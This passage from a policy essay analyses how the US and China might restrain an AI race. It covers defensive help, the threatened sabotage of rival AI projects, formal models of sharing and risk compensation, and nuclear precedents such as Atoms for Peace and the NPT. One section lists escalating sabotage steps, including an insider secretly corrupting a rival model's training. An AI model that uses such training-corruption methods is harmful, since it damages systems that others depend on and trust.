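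A much smaller offer worked better. Around New Year's Day 2000, when computers that misread the date might have caused false alarms, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched American missile-warning data. The risk was immediate, Russia could compare the data with its own radar, and the arrangement gave neither side a weapon or a missile defence. Later that year the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.

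An American offer to protect China with advanced AI would face Gorbachev's objection. Washington restricts sales of its best chips to China and keeps those restrictions out of the AI talks. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why a country that restricts chip sales to them would give them its best defence.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of reassurance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that no major power will allow another to gain a decisive lead in AI. A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the leader should foresee this and hold back. The three call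 this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe increasingly drastic steps a state could take against a rival's AI development. The state would begin by spying on the rival's developers. It could then secretly corrupt the training of a model, perhaps through an insider, so that the finished system performs worse than its developers expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

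They consider this stand-off the default because attacking an AI project looks easier than protecting it. Data centres above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and spies could still get in. To keep the stand-off stable, states would tell each other what they might do at each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect suspicious projects. AI systems might carry out some inspections, reporting only whether a site was following the rules.

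Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer threshold, since both sides know what it means to launch a missile. Nobody has defined how far ahead an AI project must be before a rival should attack it. That threshold could depend on a new training method that no satellite can see, and a very fast breakthrough might leave little time to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists setting these thresholds among the problems with no tidy technical solution.

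Sabotage may also achieve too little. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare covert attacks on AI to Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium enrichment machines in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching. An AI company can restore a model from a backup, and its researchers will remember how they built it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop an AI programme.

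Leaders may not dare to use force against a rival's AI programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might frighten a president just as much.

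Secret sabotage could also lead a government to blame an enemy for an ordinary failure. Training runs often go wrong for reasons nobody can identify at first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count this as an advantage for saboteurs because it makes sabotage harder to detect. But if everyone expects sabotage, a company whose most expensive model turns out badly might persuade its government that China was responsible, and the government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

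The sabotage theory is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a description of a stable peace. A frightened rival might attack even if the attack would buy only a few months, so the leader has a selfish reason to share some information about the safety of its own AI. If American researchers can show that they can shut down a dangerous training run, Chinese officials have less reason to sabotage it. Such evidence would do little to calm fears of what the United States might do with an AI it controlled perfectly.

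### Would better defences calm a rival?

A simple calculation shows why defensive help might or might not work. Suppose a rival expects to lose 100 if the leader gains a decisive advantage. It thinks attacking the leader's AI project has a 50% chance of preventing this but would bring a loss of 20, mostly through retaliation. Attacking makes sense if the chance of the leader gaining that advantage is more than 40%, because at 40% the expected loss an attack would prevent is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20.

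If the leader shares defences that would cut the rival's loss to 50, the rival has reason to attack only when that chance is above 80%, so it can wait. But the same defences may also protect it from retaliation. If they reduce the harm it would suffer by attacking from 20 to 10, the threshold falls back to 40% and the leader has gained nothing. As with the missile shield, protection makes the rival less afraid of its enemy but also less afraid of provoking it.

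The value of the help therefore depends heavily on which systems it protects. Helping China patch its hospital software would spare civilians but do little to protect the Chinese military from retaliation. Protecting the systems that warn China of a nuclear attack could be more valuable, because a government that trusts its own warnings has less reason to fire on a false alarm. But American engineers would have to learn how those systems work to secure them, so China would probably refuse. Sharing general methods and letting Chinese engineers apply them would be more realistic.

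Securing the data centres where China trains its best models is much riskier. If China thought an American attack on those sites would fail, it might feel safe enough to make its own bid for dominance. Under the theory of mutual sabotage, each side holds back only while its own projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to agree not to build fortified data centres, which they compare to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation.

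Yet criminals and terrorists could also break into a weakly guarded data centre and steal a model that both governments want to keep from them. Joint standards for guarding model weights could reduce that danger. They might cover how a company checks its employees and who may copy files, while each country chooses its own locks. Security good enough to stop a criminal gang would not protect the building from a missile, so helping an adversary in this way need not make a bid for dominance safe from attack.

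Even modest defensive help requires a state to give something up. A flaw in the software that runs the Chinese power grid is also a way in for American spies, and China can close it once Washington reports it. American agencies that want to be able to sabotage the grid would argue against reporting the flaw. Chinese officials know this, so a report of a serious flaw that the United States could have used might reassure them more than a promise to share a shield that nobody has built.

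## Does sharing make other states race less or more?

Helping a rival may prevent an accident or ease fears, but it can also change how hard the rival works on its own dangerous AI. If the leader in a technology race shares useful technology with the laggard, the state that is behind, the laggard has less need to compete but may also be better able to.

Few historical cases clearly show which effect is stronger, so some researchers use formal models. They specify the choices open to imaginary states and how much each state values each outcome, then look for an equilibrium, in which no state could do better by changing only its own choice. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether the United States and China fit them.

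The three models closest to the question share a co-author, the political scientist Robert Trager. Two are 2022 drafts marked preliminary, and no journal seems to have published them. The third appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2023.

### Trading technology for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states whose research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms them both. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research, and the leader then decides whether to give the laggard any of its discoveries. Every discovery is useful in itself, and any one might be a decisive breakthrough, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later round. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to reach that breakthrough.

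Two states race if they ignore each other's past behaviour. If they respond to it, they can instead make a deal in which the laggard gives up this line of research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. A leader that starts two discoveries ahead therefore stays two ahead. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently.

Both can gain from this. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer, because only the leader is trying things for the first time. In return, the leader shares its older discoveries. The laggard lets the leader have the breakthrough and everything that follows from it, which may be the hardest term for a real government to accept.

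Paying the laggard to stop racing, instead of sharing technology with it, can fail. A single large payment doesn't work because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can fail because the leader moves further ahead while the laggard sits idle, which weakens the laggard's threat to start racing again. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to bother racing, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and plans to resume racing before that point, the leader expects that and plans to stop paying even earlier, and so they never reach a deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough that the leader still has a reason to satisfy it.

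The advantage over cash is largest when useful discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away. Stafford and Trager also found cases where both kinds of deal work and others where only cash does.

The size of the gap matters for a similar reason. In one of their examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. A middle range like this exists when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If they are worth less, a laggard far enough behind may drop out without a deal, and if they are worth too much, the deal fails whatever the gap.

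Surprisingly, lower stakes can make the leader less willing to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty in that example from 4 to 1, the laggard became willing to give up the breakthrough at any distance, but the leader was no longer willing to share. The leader now had little to fear from losing, so it had little reason to share in exchange for a guaranteed win.

Neither state needs perfect knowledge of what the other is doing. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still collecting the leader's technology, but it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research. If the breakthrough is distant or accidents are likely and damaging, the laggard does better by giving up secret research and taking the free technology. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader delivers technology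 on a fixed schedule and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. This arrangement can fail through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new for a while may run out of technology to share. Stafford and Trager limited what only one state could see in each extension, so their results don't cover a deal in which neither can see what the other is doing.

This bargain depends on the threat to resume racing. The laggard must still be able to carry out the threat after years of not doing the research itself, and the leader must care enough about the distant future to be deterred by it. The two also have to agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager leave that problem open, although they suggest the leader could hand over everything it had found up to a certain date. Their real-world example of such a bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

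### When safer technology raises the risk

The second draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), examines when states use a technology they don't yet fully understand. Two states slowly learn about a new weapon. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can win without danger.

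In this model, losing is always bad, but a shared disaster is always worse. The gap between them narrows as enmity, the harm a state would suffer from its rival's victory, increases. For example, Britain would hardly neglect safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

The risk compensation that American officials feared from giving Pakistan nuclear locks can also occur in this model, as a simplified version of one decision shows. Suppose the laggard would suffer a harm of 100 from a disaster and 30 from losing, and is sure to lose if it waits. Using its new weapon now gives it a 35% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 45% chance of losing without a disaster. The expected harm from using the weapon is 20 from disaster plus 13.5 from losing, or 33.5 in total. The expected harm from waiting is only 30, so the laggard waits.

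The leader then shares a safety method that halves the chance that using the weapon causes a disaster, to 10%. The expected loss from using the weapon falls to 26.5, so the laggard, which would otherwise not have used it, now does. The overall chance of disaster therefore rises from zero to 10%.

Now suppose the two states are bitter enemies and defeat would mean a loss of 60 for the laggard. The laggard would have used the weapon even at the higher risk, because its expected loss from doing so was only 47. The same safety method then cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, as the leader hoped. Sharing safety methods may therefore do more good between enemies that are already taking the risk than between moderate rivals that are still holding back.

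Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in the full model. In an example with low enmity, if the most powerful version carried a disaster risk above about 20%, both states could avoid it until one had mastered the technology. Between 17% and 20%, they used it only if the laggard drew level. Below 17%, they always used it. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, while one that cut it almost to nothing would make a disaster less likely. Where several equilibria were possible, the draft reports the least dangerous one, so these results are best cases.

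Autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. Major militaries have held back from weapons that act with no human involved, partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety work until it would make a large difference. Researchers might also work on making a less powerful system safer, so that states have a reason to choose it.

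A newer model gives more reason for optimism about safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that choose how fast to develop AI, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, danger begins only when the best AI system gets ahead of safety research, which improves at a steady rate. The faster safety research improves, the easier it is for both companies to hold back, because they give up less growth by staying within the safe limit. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

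The two results are compatible because they concern different safety improvements. Stafford and colleagues consider making one risky system somewhat safer, which makes it more tempting to use. Fudenberg and Koh consider steadily raising the level of AI that everyone can use safely, so that states lose less by waiting. A leader that wants to calm a rival should therefore prefer a lasting programme of safety research to a one-time fix for a system the rival is afraid to use.

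Stafford and colleagues also found that the most reckless state may be a laggard that is still in contention. If it dreads losing and its crude technology has a decent chance of working, it cuts corners on safety. As it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. A laggard that fears losing less, or whose technology is too weak to win, waits instead, and the danger rises as it catches up.

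A transfer can therefore do the most harm when it takes a hostile laggard from having no chance in the race to having some chance. For example, chips that let such a state build its first model able to hack into defended networks might improve its chances enough to make taking risks worthwhile. Helping it catch up fully could be safer than helping it partway. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results too generally, and think that reducing enmity may work better than trying to adjust the gap. Their caution is justified, because their model has only three levels of knowledge and real governments rarely know how far a transfer will take a rival.

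### Is it safer to know how strong a rival is?

A transfer also gives away information. If China could use a leading American model on American servers, its engineers would learn how good the model was without seeing the weights. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states. Each starts with a certain capability and decides once how much of it to give up for safety. The state with the better remaining performance is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, and the less capability it gave up for safety, the more likely a disaster for both states. They compare a race in which both capabilities are public with one in which each state knows only its own.

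Public knowledge can make states race less or more, depending on the gap between them. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the laggard gains little by cutting corners. If they learn that they are close, both sacrifice safety for a small advantage. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of causing a disaster depends on the gap divided by the enmity. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leader be completely safe. A gap of 0.45 leads it to accept a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 a 90% chance.

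Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. In their main example, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and an 88% chance if it is 10. Public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, the level at which the same lead gives a 77% chance, and more dangerous when it was higher.

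It isn't clear where AI falls on this scale. Developers now know fairly well how to improve their models, which Emery-Xu and colleagues would take as a sign of high decisiveness. But leads have disappeared within months, and nobody has yet won a lasting victory. If a government expects a sudden, decisive breakthrough, it could be a mistake to show a close rival exactly how close it is.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the model give it mixed support. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which learned it was only slightly behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit about four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American officials who believed they were far behind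 started building quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented this build-up. But ignorance can explain only how it started, because most of it came after the United States knew it was ahead. By 1961 the United States knew it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4, and it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking an informal truce becomes more attractive. The results differ largely because the companies in this newer model can respond to each other, while the states in the earlier one choose only once. Openness is therefore most useful when states are already showing some restraint. Otherwise, telling a rival that it is close behind may only encourage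 it to race harder.

The 2023 model also can't show whether a transfer would have kept a state out of the race, because it assumes both states are racing from the start. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using shared technology or payments to identify weak laggards and keep them from racing, and cite Stafford and Trager on how that might work.

### An illustration with invented numbers

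A single example makes the effects in these models easier to compare. Suppose a laggard gets nothing from staying out of a race. If it races, it has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, spends 10 on research and expects to lose 5 from accidents. Racing is worth 20 − 10 − 5 = 5, so the laggard races.

The leader offers technology worth 12 on condition that the laggard stays out of the race. The technology could be a hosted service that the leader will cut off if it finds evidence that the laggard is racing. The laggard now compares 12 with 5 and accepts.

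Suppose instead that the leader hands over the technology once and can't take it back. The laggard then keeps the 12 whatever it does, and gains another 5 by racing. The gift gives the laggard no reason to hold back, even though it doesn't help the laggard race. Only benefits that the laggard would lose by racing give it a reason to stick to the deal.

The deal can also fail if the technology helps the laggard compete. If the laggard learns enough from using the service to raise its chance of winning to 35%, racing is worth 35 − 10 − 5 = 20 even after the leader cuts it off, which is more than the 12 it gets by not racing. The leader can save the deal by promising further deliveries that depend on good behaviour, as long as they are worth more than 8 and don't raise the laggard's chance of winning again.

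| What the leader does | Staying out is worth | Racing is worth | The laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | Races |
| Offers technology worth 12 that it can withdraw | 12 | 5 | Stays out |
| Gives the same technology for good | 12 | 17 | Races |
| Offers a withdrawable service that raises the chance of winning to 35% | 12 | 20 | Races |
| Adds later deliveries worth 10 that stop if the laggard races | 22 | 20 | Stays out |
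| Shares safety methods that prevent all accidents | 0 | 10 | Races more eagerly |
| Shares defences that reduce the prize from 100 to 60 | 0 | −3 | Stays out |

The last two rows leave out any direct benefit from the safety methods or defences, because the laggard keeps that benefit whether or not it races. Preventing accidents makes racing more attractive, which is risk compensation again, but it also makes the race less dangerous.

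Better defences can reduce the incentive to race by shrinking the prize, which is the difference between winning and losing. A state wants to win partly so that its rival doesn't win and threaten it, and this matters less if defences make losing less frightening. If the prize falls to 60, a 20% chance of winning it is worth 12, which no longer makes up for the 15 a state gives up by racing.

### Which transfers calm a race?

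A transfer tends to calm a race if the laggard would lose something valuable by racing and the transfer does little to improve the laggard's chance of winning. In the example, the offer worth 12 still works if it raises that chance from 20% to 26%, but fails if it raises it above 27%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that AI arms-control agreements are likely to be most stable when being the first to cheat improves a state's chance of winning the least.

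Regular deliveries of finished products fit this rule best. A state that receives vaccines or new warnings about software flaws every month would stop receiving them if it broke its promise, and it would learn little from them about building a frontier model. Past deliveries don't give it a reason to keep the promise, because it would keep their benefits, such as a patched hospital network, even if it broke it.

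Sharing model weights and know-how, by contrast, gives the laggard more reason to race. Both could greatly raise its chance of winning, and because the leader can't take them back, the laggard can race without losing them. The effect of sharing chips is less clear. The leader can withhold the next shipment if the laggard races, but a laggard with enough chips to train a frontier model may no longer need that shipment.

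Hosted access has the advantage that the leader can withdraw it at once, but it also has two problems. The laggard may use the model's answers to train its own model, as American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing, so a transfer that would have reduced racing increases it instead. If the laggard learns nothing from the service, hosted access has the same weakness as cash. The laggard can use the technology but falls further behind in making it, so the leader may one day cut off access without fearing a race. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as an alternative form of payment but don't test it.

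A leader could try to solve the second problem by sharing older technology, as in Stafford and Trager's deal, but that may be difficult with AI. Open-weight models follow so closely behind closed ones that the laggard may already be able to download anything old enough to share safely, so offering it would get the leader little in return. Sharing technology that also protects the leader may be a better answer. If software that detects outbreaks in the laggard's cities helps keep disease out of the leader's, the leader has its own reason to keep supplying it, and the laggard doesn't need to threaten the leader to keep receiving it.

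Transfers can also reduce racing by making it less important to win. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists this as one reason to share the gains from AI with other countries. Two newer models support the idea. In one, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors may rush to use a dangerous system even when they expect it to leave them worse off, because letting a rival use one first would be worse still. Sharing enough of the winner's prize removes this pressure.

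*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Four situations can result. Both states may prefer to pause, both may race, or each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to stay ahead, while the laggard races to overtake it. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less states need to fear catastrophe for a joint pause to be stable.

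However, a promise to share the gains has to be believable. Chinese officials would have to trust an American government with a decisive advantage to still hand over part of them, much as Gorbachev would have had to trust Reagan's successors to share missile defence. Benefits that arrive before the race is over, such as medicines and defensive software, are easier to believe in, but they give the laggard little evidence of how the leader would treat it after winning.

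The leader also has to be willing to give something up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country's security as its own capability minus some fraction of its rival's. If that fraction is one-half, a transfer that adds 12 units to the laggard's capability lowers the leader's security by 6, even if the leader loses nothing else. Governments that think this way will find it easier to share vaccines than anything their rival's army could use.

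Sharing safety methods is most likely to help if the rival is already using dangerous systems, or if the methods remove nearly all of the danger. It is most likely to backfire if the rival is cautious and the methods improve safety only slightly. A leading state would need to know which kind of rival it has, and the rival may have good reasons to hide that.

### What the models leave out

Each state in the three models is a single decision-maker, but companies do most of the racing. Even if China agreed to hold back, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still be competing with one another. Their rivalry could also increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports a recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. A government that shares capabilities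 with a lagging rival in exchange for restraint may therefore reduce the danger from that rival without making its own industry any safer.

Countries outside the bargain can undermine it. If the laggard can get similar technology worth 9 from another supplier, the leader's offer of 12 adds only 3, less than the 5 that racing is worth. Washington faces this problem because many countries can turn to Chinese chips and models. A generous deal might also encourage a state with no programme to start one in the hope of being offered a similar deal to stop. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results hold with more than two racers, but their model does not include bargains that the extra states could exploit.

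Adding theft to the first model changes both sides' reasons to make a deal. A laggard that can steal or distil what it wants has less reason to accept older discoveries in exchange for restraint. But theft also keeps the laggard close behind, so the leader has reason to keep offering that deal. The models also leave out sabotage. A rival that could wreck the leader's data centres could bargain with that threat as well as the threat of racing.

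Domestic politics may be the most serious omission from Stafford and Trager's model. In their deal, the leading state cuts off deliveries only if the laggard cheats, and keeps its side of the bargain for as long as the threat of a race makes that worthwhile. In practice, elections can bring in a new president who cancels a predecessor's deal. The June 2026 order cut off American allies that had broken no promise, and an adversary would expect worse treatment. If the laggard in the illustration thinks it has only a 40% chance of receiving the technology worth 12, the offer is worth 4.8 to it, slightly less than racing.

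## What can a leader offer in return for restraint, and has such a bargain worked?

The closest precedent for trading technology for restraint is nuclear. Since the 1950s, countries with advanced nuclear industries have offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promise not to build bombs. Most proposals for a similar bargain over AI follow this model and share its weaknesses.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

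In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States wanted to share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Under this policy, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was meant to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. But in the early years many recipients only promised to use what they received peacefully.

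The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange more formal. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they gained a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

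President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of the difference, because bombs are also expensive and the superpowers protected or threatened many of the countries most likely to want them.

Some countries have accepted a stricter version of the exchange. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to make nuclear fuel, which requires equipment that can also make material for a bomb. It now runs four South Korean-built reactors. Cleary writes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that Taiwan accepted the same condition. But the State Department was reluctant to call the condition a "gold standard" that other countries should meet.

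### India's 1974 test

India shows how the exchange can fail. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give it a research reactor, later called Cirus, and the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water. India promised to use both peacefully, but neither supplier secured the right to inspect the reactor. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from Cirus and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

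Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. A 1978 US law required most recipients of American nuclear exports to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, not just the ones Americans had helped build. The law also provided for halting exports to a country that tested a nuclear device, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

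These measures came too late to stop India, which could make its own fuel for Cirus and ran the reactor until 2010. The punishment did not last either. In 2008 the United States wanted India as a partner, so it persuaded the other suppliers to exempt India from the rule on inspections, even though India had kept its bombs.

### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Researchers disagree about whether India was typical. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

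*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) studied a narrower kind of help, such as bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Three of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 had received such help. In 1958 Israel had little more than a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, and Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. The Soviet Union helped China, which later helped Pakistan. The Soviet Union and China refused Egypt's requests for such help in the 1960s, and Egypt never built a bomb.

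Across all the countries in the study, those that received sensitive help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. However, six of the nine nuclear-armed countries acquired them without it, and suppliers may choose to help countries already determined to succeed.

Miller (2017) studied nuclear power stations in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Between 1954 and 2000, countries building or running power reactors started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. Over twenty years, those rates would mean about a 10% chance of starting one, compared with 4%.

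But countries with power reactors are also richer and more industrial. Once Miller took this into account, their odds of starting a weapons programme were only 40% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A strong industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that the analysis could have missed a moderate effect because so few countries start weapons programmes. But in seven of the nine main calculations, countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek the bomb.

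Power reactors also made little difference to whether a weapons programme succeeded. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought a bomb alongside an energy programme have built one, compared with three of the eight that sought a bomb without an energy programme.

Miller's explanation is that a nuclear power programme makes a country better able to build a bomb but also easier to watch and punish. In 60 declassified assessments, American intelligence underestimated 15% of weapons programmes in countries with power reactors and 52% of those in countries without them. But analysts overestimated programmes far more often in countries with reactors, so they may have been more suspicious of those countries rather than better informed about them.

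Most power reactors also need a steady supply of imported fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials discussed American demands that they restrict their nuclear work. Most thought Taiwan had to accept, because it expected to get half its electricity from reactors that ran on American-controlled fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure, and both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. France avoided this dependence by choosing reactors that ran without foreign fuel and could make plutonium for bombs.

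### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about what counts as help. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those signed by more than twenty countries that never started building a power reactor. Miller counts reactors that generate electricity or are under construction. Cirus was a research reactor, so Miller's measure leaves out the help that gave India its plutonium.

Both findings could therefore be right. Training and a small reactor can give a country useful skills without making it depend on the supplier for long. A power station adds to those skills but also creates a need for fuel, which the supplier can withhold.

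The effect of help is also hard to separate from the reasons a country got it. A threatened government may ask for civilian nuclear help because it already wants a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that suppliers mostly sign agreements to strengthen friends or gain an advantage over enemies, with very little sign that they do so to prevent proliferation. Many of the agreements in these studies were therefore probably never serious attempts to secure restraint.

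### Did security guarantees restrain allies?

The superpowers also offered protection, which left allies with less need for a bomb of their own. A superpower could threaten to withdraw that protection from a country that started building one, as the United States did with both Taiwan and South Korea.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that countries with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect. Comparing countries with and without guarantees is difficult because the United States tends to protect its closest friends, which may follow its wishes even without a guarantee, but has also protected countries such as West Germany partly to keep them from wanting a bomb.

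Individual cases suggest that a promise of protection keeps an ally from seeking nuclear weapons as long as the ally believes it. South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme soon after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. France built its own bomb despite belonging to NATO, because its leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for a weaker commitment, a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Any government considering a similar bargain over AI will notice that the United States and Britain had not promised to fight for Ukraine.

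A security guarantee would also make up for less of what a state loses by giving up frontier AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. South Korea could do without a bomb if American forces kept the North out. If it gave up frontier AI, it might depend on foreign companies for the AI in its banks, hospitals and weapons, even with American protection.

### What the AI proposals offer

Claire Dennis and colleagues, writing for GovAI, divide the possible offers into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Resources such as chips and training give the recipient the most independence but help it compete. Access is easier to control, though some countries lack the electricity or internet connections to use it well. Money is the most flexible, but companies and taxpayers may refuse to pay.

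They doubt that sharing is always necessary, because much of AI already spreads through ordinary trade. But when they wrote in early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Cheap access could therefore be a serious offer to poorer countries, although falling prices make it less valuable as a bargaining tool.

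Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) builds these benefits into an agreement modelled on Atoms for Peace. A coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate its own frontier developers and keep dangerous models from spreading. It would also share AI's benefits with other countries, partly to compensate them for following its rules. Such an agreement could also penalise outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal in which certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

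Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a harder bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would use its control of chips to gain a clear lead in AI and turn that lead into military superiority. It would then offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported the coalition and its promotion of democracy. Eventually even the coalition's adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the benefits. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace.

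Amodei's later essays put more weight on keeping the lead. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) argued that strict chip controls could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models, at least for a while, but that China should still benefit from AI in medicine and science. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he again opposed selling advanced chips to China and said that democracies must not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. That limit might reassure their own citizens, but it does little to reassure a Chinese official worried about the coalition's army.

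### Why a rival may ask for power

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government could trade for cooperation, distinguishes two kinds of offer. Benefit sharing gives another state something useful without much changing the balance of power between it and the leader. Power sharing strengthens the recipient relative to the leader, for example by giving it important security capabilities or a say in how the leader uses its best models.

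| Offer | Can the leader take it back? | Does it shift power? |
|---|---|---|
| Money, medicines or power grids | It can stop future deliveries | Little, unless the sums are huge |
| Hosted use of older or specialised models | Yes, at once | Little |
| A promise of military protection | Yes, perhaps just when the recipient needs it | Somewhat |
| Membership of a committee that advises on testing | Yes | Little |
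| A veto over training or using the most powerful models | Not easily, if the recipient controls part of the system | Yes |
| Copies of the best models | No | A great deal |

A small country that was never going to build a frontier model may be satisfied with benefits. China would give up far more, because its own programme also protects it if the United States breaks its word. Once Chinese engineers had moved to other work and their chips were out of date, China couldn't quickly restart the programme.

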